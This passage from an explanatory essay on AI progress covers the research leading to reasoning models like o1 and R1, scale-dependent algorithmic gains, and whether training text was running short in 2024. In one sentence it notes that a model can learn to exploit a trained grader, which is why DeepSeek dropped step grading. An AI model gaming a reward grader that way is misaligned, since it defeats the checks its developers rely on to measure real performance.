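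The results also depend on which curve the researchers drew through the old data. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them easier to find in slow-moving trends. If a record has barely changed for centuries, a modest improvement can equal hundreds of years of progress. In AI, where training compute has grown about fourfold a year, ten years of progress would mean about a millionfold increase. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o1 beat the previous record by 7.1 points, which is about ten months of progress at the pre-2024 rate. The previous record, set by o1-preview, was roughly three months old. This suggests that o1 came only about seven months early, which AI Impacts would not have counted as a jump.

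An invention that produces a sudden jump in results may still build on earlier work. Physicists in Chicago had a small nuclear reactor running in 1942, two and a half years before the first atomic explosion. They learned a great deal from it that they needed for the bomb, but the reactor was not a slightly weaker weapon. AI reasoning models raise the same question of whether the steps leading up to them were weaker versions of the final product or only provided useful knowledge.

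### From school mathematics to o1

In October 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, and a method for solving more of them. They trained GPT-3 to write out its solutions, had it attempt each training problem 100 times, and marked every attempt by its final answer. They then trained another model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution would be marked correct. To answer a new question, the system wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. This raised the score of the largest GPT-3 from about 33% to 55%. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outscored the 175-billion-parameter model without one.

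Cobbe's team got better answers by using more inference compute three years before o1. They also found that accuracy fell with more than about 400 attempts per question, because of the problem with imperfect checkers that Narayanan and colleagues later described.

In early 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google got a similar score without further training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, and the model imitated them. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 18% to 57%. Models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters got little or no benefit. Writing out the steps had already helped Cobbe's small model, which scored 21% when trained to show its working and 5% when trained to give only the answer.

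In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues, at Stanford and Google, used a model's own reasoning to train it. Their program, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), worked in a loop:

1. The model attempts each problem and writes out its reasoning.
2. The program keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the program supplies the answer and has the model write reasoning that leads to it.
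4. The researchers train the original model on everything the program kept, and start again.

A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 60% when trained only to give answers. A GPT-3 model about thirty times its size scored 73%. On GSM8K, the smaller model's score rose only from 5.8% to 10.7%. The team also tried the loop on the older GPT-2 for simple arithmetic, but the model did not improve because it produced too little correct reasoning to learn from.

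In May 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI returned to verifiers and trained one to grade each step of a solution. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. A model based on GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the verifier chose one. The chosen solution was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a verifier trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

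### What o1 added

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and credited its reasoning to large-scale reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. The preview version available to customers at the time solved about 45%.

Cobbe's and Lightman's systems had used extra inference compute to write many separate solutions, while o1 used it to write one long solution, correcting mistakes along the way. OpenAI published charts in which accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used, both for reinforcement learning and for answering. This relationship was something like a scaling law for reasoning, and it gave OpenAI a reason to invest much more in reasoning.

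The compute axes on those charts had no numbers. OpenAI didn't disclose the learning algorithm, the training problems, how it scored attempts, the size of the model or the compute it used. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users and showed them a summary, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much o1 drew on any of the earlier papers. Cobbe, Jason Wei and Lightman are all on OpenAI's list of contributors to o1, so some of the people who built it knew that work.

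In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1, and published much of its method. DeepSeek began with an ordinary pre-trained model, called V3-Base, and trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on problems that a program could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and the program rewarded the correct ones. A formula then compared each answer with its group:

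advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and each gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6. The training algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. R1-Zero also got a small reward for using the right format, but nobody showed it how to reason. During training, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71% and its answers grew longer.

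DeepSeek first trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with more training on examples. In DeepSeek's report, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and o1 scored 79.2%.

This history fits Christiano's argument fairly well. By mid-2023 researchers had published systems that reasoned in writing, learned from their own correct answers and used extra computation to improve accuracy. These were weaker versions of o1, not just background knowledge for building it. The tests that AI systems could handle also got harder step by step. In an announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei ranks four of these tests by how long the best humans take to solve a problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, 1 minute for the competition problems Lightman used, 10 minutes for AIME and 100 minutes for the International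 Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

Still, going from 12% to 74% on AIME in a few months would have looked abrupt to anyone following that contest. One explanation is that companies had put so little compute into post-training until then that adding a little more could produce a large gain, as with the chimpanzees.

### Many small improvements, or a few large ones?

Even if every breakthrough has weaker forerunners, most progress might still come from a few large advances. Research on algorithmic efficiency provides evidence on this by measuring how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result as an older one.

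Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used results from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that each year of research made parameters and training tokens more effective by a constant percentage. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, training would have become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, and they did not observe a gain of that size directly.

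The improvement looks steady partly because Ho and colleagues assumed a constant pace. When they allowed the pace to change once, at the start of a chosen year, only a change in 2017 made a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards. They did not consider this result strong evidence, because their data were so noisy that only a drastic change would stand out. But 2017 was the year Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, with an interval from 3 to 46. That would equal almost two years of ordinary progress.

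Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where the efficiency gains had come from. They switched individual components of a small modern transformer back to older versions and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. The separate savings, including the one from the transformer itself, multiply to a factor of 21.7 over an older kind of model, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9.

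They concluded that much of the remaining gain depends on scale. An improvement is scale-dependent if the share of compute it saves changes with the size of the training run. Suppose an old method halves its error with every thousandfold increase in compute, a new one halves it with every hundredfold increase, and both have an error of 8 at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The new method then needs a tenth of the old one's compute to reach an error of 4, and a hundredth to reach an error of 2.

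| Error to reach | Compute with new method | Compute with old method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP | None |
| 4 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 10 times |
| 2 | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 times |
| 1 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000 times |

The new method would show no benefit when tested on a small budget but would look like a breakthrough on a huge one. Its saving over the old method grows with the square root of the compute. If companies used four times as much compute every year, the measured saving would double every year without any further invention.

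Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can directly access every earlier token in its input. On their fitted curves, halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. Within the range they tested, the transformer's compute saving grew from a factor of 7.9 to a factor of 29.

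The study found one other change whose benefit depends on scale, the move from OpenAI's 2020 advice on splitting compute between parameters and training text to the Chinchilla advice of 2022. By the study's formula, this move reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.8 for a run of 10²¹ FLOP and about 7 for one of 10²³ FLOP.

Extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, the saving from these two changes is a factor of about 1,300, out of a total of 3,360. That is 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and the transformer alone provides 72%. On this account, algorithmic progress came mostly from a couple of ideas and from the growth in compute that made them more valuable. Ho and colleagues could easily have mistaken this for steady progress. Their formula gave the transformer a fixed advantage, and models were getting bigger every year, so any advantage that grew with size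 would have looked like improvement over time.

The exact numbers are uncertain. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest transformers in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and the 2023 estimate assumes about 65,000 times as much compute. If the difference between the two fitted exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, with the curves kept fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, instead of 3,360. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers well and have hardly tried with LSTMs, so the LSTMs may have done worse than they could have.

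The gap between the two papers is also larger than it appears. Gundlach and colleagues say that their 3,360-fold gain leaves only a factor of 6.5 unexplained, but they compare 11 years of progress with a figure Ho and colleagues calculated for about nine years. At a halving every eight months, 11 years would give a roughly 90,000-fold gain, leaving a factor of about 28 unexplained. Better training text, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, could account for some of that gap.

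Scale dependence matters more when the compared models are further apart in training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP the next. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tries the new methods at the old budget, the gain might be 2.5 times. The difference is modest because compute only tripled. In a comparison with the models of 2012, scale can account for most of the apparent progress.

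These results count against the idea that large advances are many small ones added together, at least for the efficiency of pre-training up to 2023. They don't contradict Christiano, because the transformer had forerunners too. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention, the mechanism that lets a model look back at earlier words, to a translation program. The transformer kept attention and removed the step-by-step reading. This modest change became more valuable as companies trained bigger models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that other such ideas may be going unnoticed, because they look useless at the scale at which researchers can afford to test them.

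### Working backwards from a breakthrough

The history of o1 above starts with a success and works backward to the research that preceded it. Any success will seem to have a clear line of work leading up to it, because people remember the work that turned out to matter and forget the rest.

Suppose 100 lines of research are under way and 10 of them will lead to a breakthrough. All 10 show small early gains, but so do 72 of the other 90. A historian who studies the breakthroughs will find that every one grew out of small advances. But a line of research that shows small early gains has a 10 in 82 chance of leading to a breakthrough, or about 12%, compared with 10% for a line picked at random. Early gains are almost useless for predicting breakthroughs, because the lines that fail show them nearly as often.

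Grading a model's individual reasoning steps, as Lightman's team did in 2023, may have been a dead end. DeepSeek reported that it tried this and gave it up because steps were hard to define and judge reliably, and because a model can learn to exploit a trained grader. Instead, it checked final answers to reasoning problems with simple rules, which is closer to STaR. If OpenAI did the same for o1, the 2023 work is part of the history of reasoning models mainly because it also came from OpenAI and used the same kind of problems.

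Better evidence would require choosing which methods to follow before knowing the results. In early 2022 someone could have listed every published method that raised scores on GSM8K, defined what would count as a breakthrough by 2025, and followed the whole list. Comparing these methods' success rate with that of methods that showed no early gains would measure how well small advances predict large ones. For scale-dependent methods, a developer could publish a forecast based on small runs before starting a large one. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4. It says it predicted the final loss shortly after the run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, though it published the prediction only afterwards. That prediction tested a smooth trend, and predicting a new method like o1's would be much harder.

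Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded some of their disagreement in advance. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post from early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky's figure was above 16%. Christiano also explained how he would change his mind if it happened. Google and OpenAI both reached that standard in July 2025, as *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes.

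Yudkowsky had given the result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so it favours Yudkowsky's outlook by about two to one. This is weak evidence, and it concerns how soon AI would get this good at mathematics as much as whether progress is smooth. Alexander Wei's sequence of tests puts the olympiad one step after AIME, but he drew it up after the result was known. Three years earlier, Christiano, who expected gradual progress, had thought a gold medal by 2025 very unlikely.

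## Was training data running out in 2024?

Most of the November 2024 reports used claim (d), that training data was running out, to explain the other three. But "data" could mean several things, and a company might be short of any of these:

- text of any kind
- text good enough to be worth training on
- text that the law and website owners allow developers to collect
- examples of particular skills, such as long chains of reasoning

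The web held far more text in 2024 than any company was known to have trained on, but very few records of people thinking aloud through a three-hour programming problem. Counting tokens can show whether text overall was running out, but it is much less informative about the supply of specific kinds of text, such as these records.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they largely rewrote in June 2024, started with the indexed web, the pages a search engine can find. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

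250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three inputs are uncertain, so they gave each one a range and simulated the result. This produced a somewhat higher median and a very wide interval:

| Source | Tokens (median) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |

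Much of this text is junk or duplicates. In one study they cite, a model did best when its developers kept only a tenth of a Common Crawl sample. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates, then multiplied the total by up to five because a model can learn from more than one pass over the data. Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting it three times gives about 300 trillion, their estimate of the "effective" data stock, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

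On the demand side, the largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens, and the trend since 2010 was growth of about 2.4 times a year. Four more years of that growth gives 330 trillion tokens in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues gave equal weight to a second projection, based on how much compute companies were likely to have. Its formula follows from the two rules of thumb for compute-efficient training:

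tokens = √(20 × training compute / 6)

In the combined forecast, the median year in which a single training run would use the whole stock of training data is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The researchers did not expect progress to stop then.

The date when the text would run out is less uncertain than the amount of text, because demand was growing so fast. If the web had ten times as much usable text as estimated, demand growing by a factor of 2.4 a year would exhaust it about two years and seven months later than projected.

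### Why the forecast moved from 2024 to 2028

The first version of the forecast, published in November 2022, looked much more alarming. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2024, with 90% intervals from early 2023 to late 2025. Low-quality text would last until about 2032 on one projection and 2040 on the other. But they gave only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, because they expected developers to learn to use data better.

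Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the rewritten paper, explains why the estimate of available data grew. In 2022 the researchers assumed that good training text was about half web pages and half curated collections such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web text could work better than the curated collections, which raised the estimate by a factor of five. Experiments with repeated data raised it by another factor of two to five. The new estimate was about 30 times the old one, but it moved the projected date for running out of data by only four years.

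Five months before the news reports of Orion's disappointing results, the researchers who made the 2022 forecast had replaced it, because they no longer believed that good text was so scarce. Someone who remembered the old forecast could easily have seen Orion's results as its fulfilment, since they came around the time it had predicted a shortage. *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (Jones, 2024), a feature in Nature that December, gave the newer forecast's date of 2028 and quoted someone who didn't think anyone at the large AI companies was panicking.

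### What the training runs of 2024 needed

The formula above gives the number of tokens for a compute-efficient run of any size:

| Training run | Compute | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 trillion |
| GPT-4.5, low estimate | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 18 trillion |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 26 trillion |
| GPT-4.5, high estimate | 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 38 trillion |
| 300 times GPT-4 | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 140 trillion |

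OpenAI has not said how much text it used for Orion. The two largest disclosed training sets of 2024 were Alibaba's 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 and Meta's 15 trillion for Llama 3. Anyone could download FineWeb, a filtered web collection of 15 trillion tokens, or RedPajama 2, one of 30 trillion. By spring 2025, Alibaba had trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens and Meta had trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion.

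These totals may include synthetic text and other material, so developers may not have found 20 trillion more tokens of good human writing. But the totals are hard to reconcile with Reuters' statement that AI models had exhausted the world's easily accessible data. The web had enough text for a training run of Orion's size, which needed more than GPT-4's did.

Training on too little text would also have raised the loss only slightly. With 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and only Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, used once, OpenAI could have trained a model with 2.2 trillion parameters instead of the more efficient 1.3 trillion parameters on 26 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that this would have raised the loss by about 0.007, and the corrected version predicts less than 0.001. The whole step up from GPT-4 would have lowered the loss by 0.03 to 0.04, so a shortage of that size would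 have cancelled at most about a sixth of the improvement.

That calculation assumes all the text is equally good. Scaling laws describe what happens when developers draw more text from the same mixture, as commenters on a forum post about scaling pointed out. If OpenAI had already used its best text for GPT-4, the next ten trillion tokens could have been worse, and the formula would have predicted too large an improvement. A shortage of good text could therefore have hurt Orion even though trillions of unused tokens remained on the web. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI hasn't published what either model was trained on.

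### Small models and sparse models

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is uncertain. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024), a post by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, compares several attempts to measure the best ratio. In each attempt, researchers trained models of different sizes and fitted an exponent b, where the best number of tokens grows as compute to the power b. The ratio of tokens to parameters grows as compute to the power 2b − 1. If b is 0.5, the ratio stays constant, but a slightly higher b raises it substantially over many orders of magnitude of compute.

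| Measured by | Exponent b | Tokens per parameter at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Tokens needed at 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 12 | 95 trillion |
| Usual rule of thumb | 0.50 | 20 | 140 trillion |
| Meta, for Llama 3 | 0.53 | 41 | 235 trillion |
| Imbue, an AI startup | 0.59 | 154 | 615 trillion |

The last column extends Nesov's figures to the larger run. None of the experiments used more than about 10²² FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of 600,000 in compute. Nesov concluded that the best ratio for very large runs could be anywhere from 20 to 200.

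Companies also increase the demand for data by deliberately exceeding the efficient ratio of tokens to parameters, which gives them smaller models that are cheaper to run. With compute fixed, raising the ratio by a factor of k requires √k times as many tokens. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on more than 200 tokens per parameter, about ten times the efficient ratio. At that ratio, a run with ten times GPT-4's compute would need 82 trillion tokens instead of 26 trillion, and would produce a model a third of the size.

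Villalobos and colleagues estimated that if companies used five times the efficient ratio, a single run would use the whole stock by 2027, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 100 times the ratio, which might be profitable for a company with enough customers, this would happen by 2025. However, ratios that extreme were typical only of small models. Meta used such a ratio for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose 15 trillion training tokens were far less than the whole stock.

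Sparse models may need even more text. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, uses only a few of its many parts for each token, so a company can build a very large model without a matching rise in computing costs. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) cites a January 2025 paper which found that, compared with a dense model, the best number of training tokens per active parameter was about three times as high when an eighth of the model was active, and six times as high when a thirty-second was.

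Nesov multiplied Meta's ratio of 40 tokens per parameter by six and got 240. He thought a company could carry out a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, which would need 400 trillion tokens at that ratio. That is more than all of Common Crawl, which he estimated at about 240 trillion tokens before filtering. A run with ten times GPT-4's compute would need about 90 trillion.

A company without that much text could still train a sparse model, though it would save less compute. But a few months earlier, Nesov had described a 2024 paper with the opposite implication, that sparse models with thousands of small parts need fewer tokens per active parameter as they grow, down to about eight at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that were right, the same text would support about ten times as much compute for these models as for dense ones.

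### Nesov's estimate of when text would run short

Before he took sparse models into account, Nesov estimated that natural text would not seriously constrain training until about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 300 times GPT-4's compute. The figure comes from Nesov (2024), in *What o3 Becomes by 2028*, and rests on three assumptions:

1. There are 50 trillion useful tokens. Nesov called this a guess.
2. A model can use them five times with little penalty.
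3. The efficient ratio is 60 tokens per parameter.

Five passes over 50 trillion tokens amount to 250 trillion training tokens. At 60 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 4.2 trillion parameters. Multiplying the parameters by the training tokens, and then by six, gives a training compute of 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov thought that 15 passes over the same text could support 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with some loss of quality.

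The result is very sensitive to the first two assumptions, because compute rises with the square of the number of tokens. Changing the inputs gives these limits:

| Useful tokens | Passes | Tokens per parameter | Compute at which text runs short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trillion | 5 | 60 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 50 trillion | 5 | 20 | 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 50 trillion | 5 | 240 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 25 trillion | 5 | 60 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
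| 50 trillion | 2 | 60 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 25 trillion | 2 | 60 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 25 trillion | 2 | 240 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

If Nesov was wrong about only one assumption, by the amount in the table, there was still enough text for GPT-4.5. If he was wrong about two, the limit could fall within the estimated range of GPT-4.5's compute. If he was wrong about all three, OpenAI would have passed the limit.

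The guess of 50 trillion tokens is, if anything, cautious, since Epoch's method implies roughly 100 trillion for a single pass. The assumption about repetition is weaker because it comes from experiments with far smaller models and training sets. A commenter on Nesov's 2025 post also suspected that a set of tens of trillions of tokens already covers the same facts many times in different words, so further passes would add less.

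Nesov's estimate therefore makes a general shortage of text unlikely at Orion's scale, though it can't exclude one. He thought models of that size needed better selection of data more than a larger amount. The margin is much smaller for later runs. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, another forum discussion, describes text data as "plausibly in some trouble" even for training with 2026 levels of compute.

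### Websites that block crawlers

AI companies collect web text with crawlers, programs that move from page to page and copy what they find. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers should stay away and from which pages. Crawlers can ignore the file, but the major search engines follow it, and many AI companies say they do too.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) studied how these requests had changed. The researchers used an internet archive to look up the robots.txt files and terms of service of websites in three public training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, month by month from 2016 to April 2024. One sample contained about 4,000 of the largest sources, and another contained 10,000 sites picked at random.

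Blocking rose sharply after OpenAI and Google announced names for their AI crawlers in mid-2023. Until then, about 1% of the tokens in the three collections came from sites that completely blocked at least one AI organisation. By April 2024, that share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among the news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%.

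OpenAI was the company that websites blocked most. In the largest C4 sources, the sites that blocked each crawler accounted for these shares of the tokens:

| Crawler | Share of tokens blocked |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google's AI crawler | 9.8% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Google Search | 1.0% |

Some of these differences were accidental. A site has to name every crawler it wants to block, and many owners had never heard of the smaller companies. Other owners listed a name that Anthropic didn't recognise and left out its real crawler.

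The terms of service were stricter and restricted the use of 45% to 55% of all tokens in the three collections. Most crawlers don't read these terms, though a website owner might be able to enforce them in court. Longpre and colleagues forecast that by April 2025 robots.txt files would fully restrict another 2 to 4 percentage points of all tokens and 7 to 11 points of those from the largest sources.

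These restrictions probably had little effect on Orion. Blocking a crawler prevents future visits but doesn't delete the copies a company already has, and most of the blocking began after years of crawling. Losing 7% of all text would lower Nesov's compute limit by about 14%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The loss of recent text from news sites and forums was more serious. A model trained without it would know less about the latest events, but there is no obvious reason it would do badly at programming.

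Much more data was never legally available for training. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Training on private messages would violate their senders' privacy, and no single company controls all the platforms. Even if a company could use all of this data, the supply would last only about a year and a half longer.

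### Too few examples of particular skills

Longpre and colleagues also compared web text with what people ask chatbots to do. News made up nearly 40% of the tokens in C4's largest sources, but fewer than 1% of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled were about news. More than 30% asked for creative writing such as stories, role-play or poetry, which was rare in those sources. The conversations came from a free service on a technical website, so they may not represent ordinary users. Still, a training set can contain trillions of tokens but few good examples of the work a model will be asked to do.

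Long reasoning is probably the clearest case of a shortage in training data. People publish finished proofs and working programs but rarely write down the wrong turns they took, so more web pages of the usual kind wouldn't fix the shortage.

But the missing examples needn't be numerous. Nesov describes a study, s1, in which about 1,000 written-out chains of reasoning were enough to bring a model close to the level of models trained with reinforcement learning. A company can afford to commission that many examples, but paying people to write ordinary text in bulk is impractical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people writing full-time at 40 words a minute would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

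### Did a shortage of data weaken Orion?

The evidence that a shortage of data slowed progress comes from a few unnamed people who blamed a lack of good text or, in Bloomberg's report, a lack of code. Employees could see the training data and the internal test results, so their opinion deserves some weight. But none of the reports described an experiment that separated the effect of the data from everything else that had changed since GPT-4.

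OpenAI could run such an experiment by training several small models with the same compute and different amounts of code, measuring how much having less code hurts, and working out what that implies for a model of Orion's size. It could also compare the raw pre-trained model's loss with the loss it had predicted, separately for code and for ordinary prose. If the loss matched the prediction on prose but not on code, that would be strong evidence of a shortage of code.

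The published scores are slight evidence for this. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the odds of a correct answer rose 5.7-fold in competition mathematics and 2.2-fold on science questions, but only 1.4-fold and 1.6-fold on the two coding tests. However, the odds rose even less on multilingual questions, 1.3-fold, and equal gains in skill can change scores on different benchmarks by different amounts. The two models were also post-trained differently, and post-training affects coding a great deal.

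Several other explanations fit the reports at least as well. The increase in compute was smaller than the one before GPT-4, the sources tested a model that hadn't finished post-training, and at least one large run had gone badly. Nesov suggested that large batch sizes were another cause. During training, a model adjusts its parameters after each batch of text. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips needs very large batches to keep every chip busy, so the model gets fewer adjustments from the same amount of text, and some of the compute is wasted. A commenter doubted that this was a serious problem for the big companies.

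The batch problem wouldn't have affected Google, whose own chips allow smaller batches, yet employees there also reported disappointing results. The best argument for the data explanation is that a shortage of good text could have affected OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the same time, because all three train on much the same internet. But all three had also promised a great deal from larger models, so ordinary diminishing returns could have disappointed them all. GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were about what its compute predicted, so there is little shortfall for a data shortage to explain. A lack of good code may well have made Orion somewhat worse at programming, but nobody has published evidence that a lack of text was the main cause of its weak results.

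## Can models keep improving when new text is scarce?

Companies may have had enough text in 2024, but their training sets were growing about 2.4-fold a year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the web's growth at only about 3% a year. A company that runs short can train on the same text again, have models write more, use tasks that a program can grade, or pay for new material. Researchers have tested most of these options, but usually on models far smaller than the ones people use.

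### Training on the same text again

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

equivalent fresh tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four passes over the data means R = 3. R* determines how quickly repeats lose value. Its fitted value was about 15, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before.

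| Passes over the data | Equivalent sets of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

In the largest test, a model trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained for one pass on 178 billion. The difference is about 0.01, roughly a third of the improvement that the scaling laws predicted for a tenfold step beyond GPT-4. The compute for an efficient run grows with the square of the number of training tokens, so making four passes over its data lets a company use 16 times as much compute. That is enough for two more years at the recent growth rate of about fourfold a year.

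A model that sees the same text too often overfits, which means it memorises particular passages and gets worse at predicting new ones. Muennighoff's team saw this in some of their models, including ones trained for 44 passes, but their formula can't represent it because under the formula extra passes always help a little.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version the penalty is:

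P × R × N / U

N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Repeated tokens count as fully as fresh ones elsewhere in the formula, but they also increase this penalty, and they increase it more for a large model than for a small one. Lovelace and colleagues tested a more flexible version of their formula against two older ones. They gave each formula the same 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, then trained the model it recommended:

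| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff's | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace's | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. With a fixed supply of text, a larger model trained for fewer passes did best.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared models trained on repeated text with same-size models trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. After that, the value fell faster than Muennighoff's formula predicts. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half as much as a fresh one after about five and a half passes. Muennighoff's formula puts that point at about 25 passes.

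Chai and Xiong also found that the best number of passes depends on whether the supply of text grows with the model. With the amount of unique text held fixed, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the text along with the model, the best number barely changed. A company that has used up the good text on the web has a fixed supply, so it can probably expect a few useful passes, not dozens. Nesov's estimate of when text would run short assumed five passes and 60 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Chai and Xiong's formula reaches the half-value point after about seven passes, so five passes would be less useful than the same amount of new text but still worthwhile.

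### Getting more from a small amount of text

These limits depend partly on how companies train their models. Engineers usually make memorising harder through weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. Kim and colleagues trained large models on only 200 million tokens and found that the best amount of weight decay was up to 30 times the usual setting. With that much weight decay, results kept improving as models got larger, whereas with the usual setting they eventually got worse.

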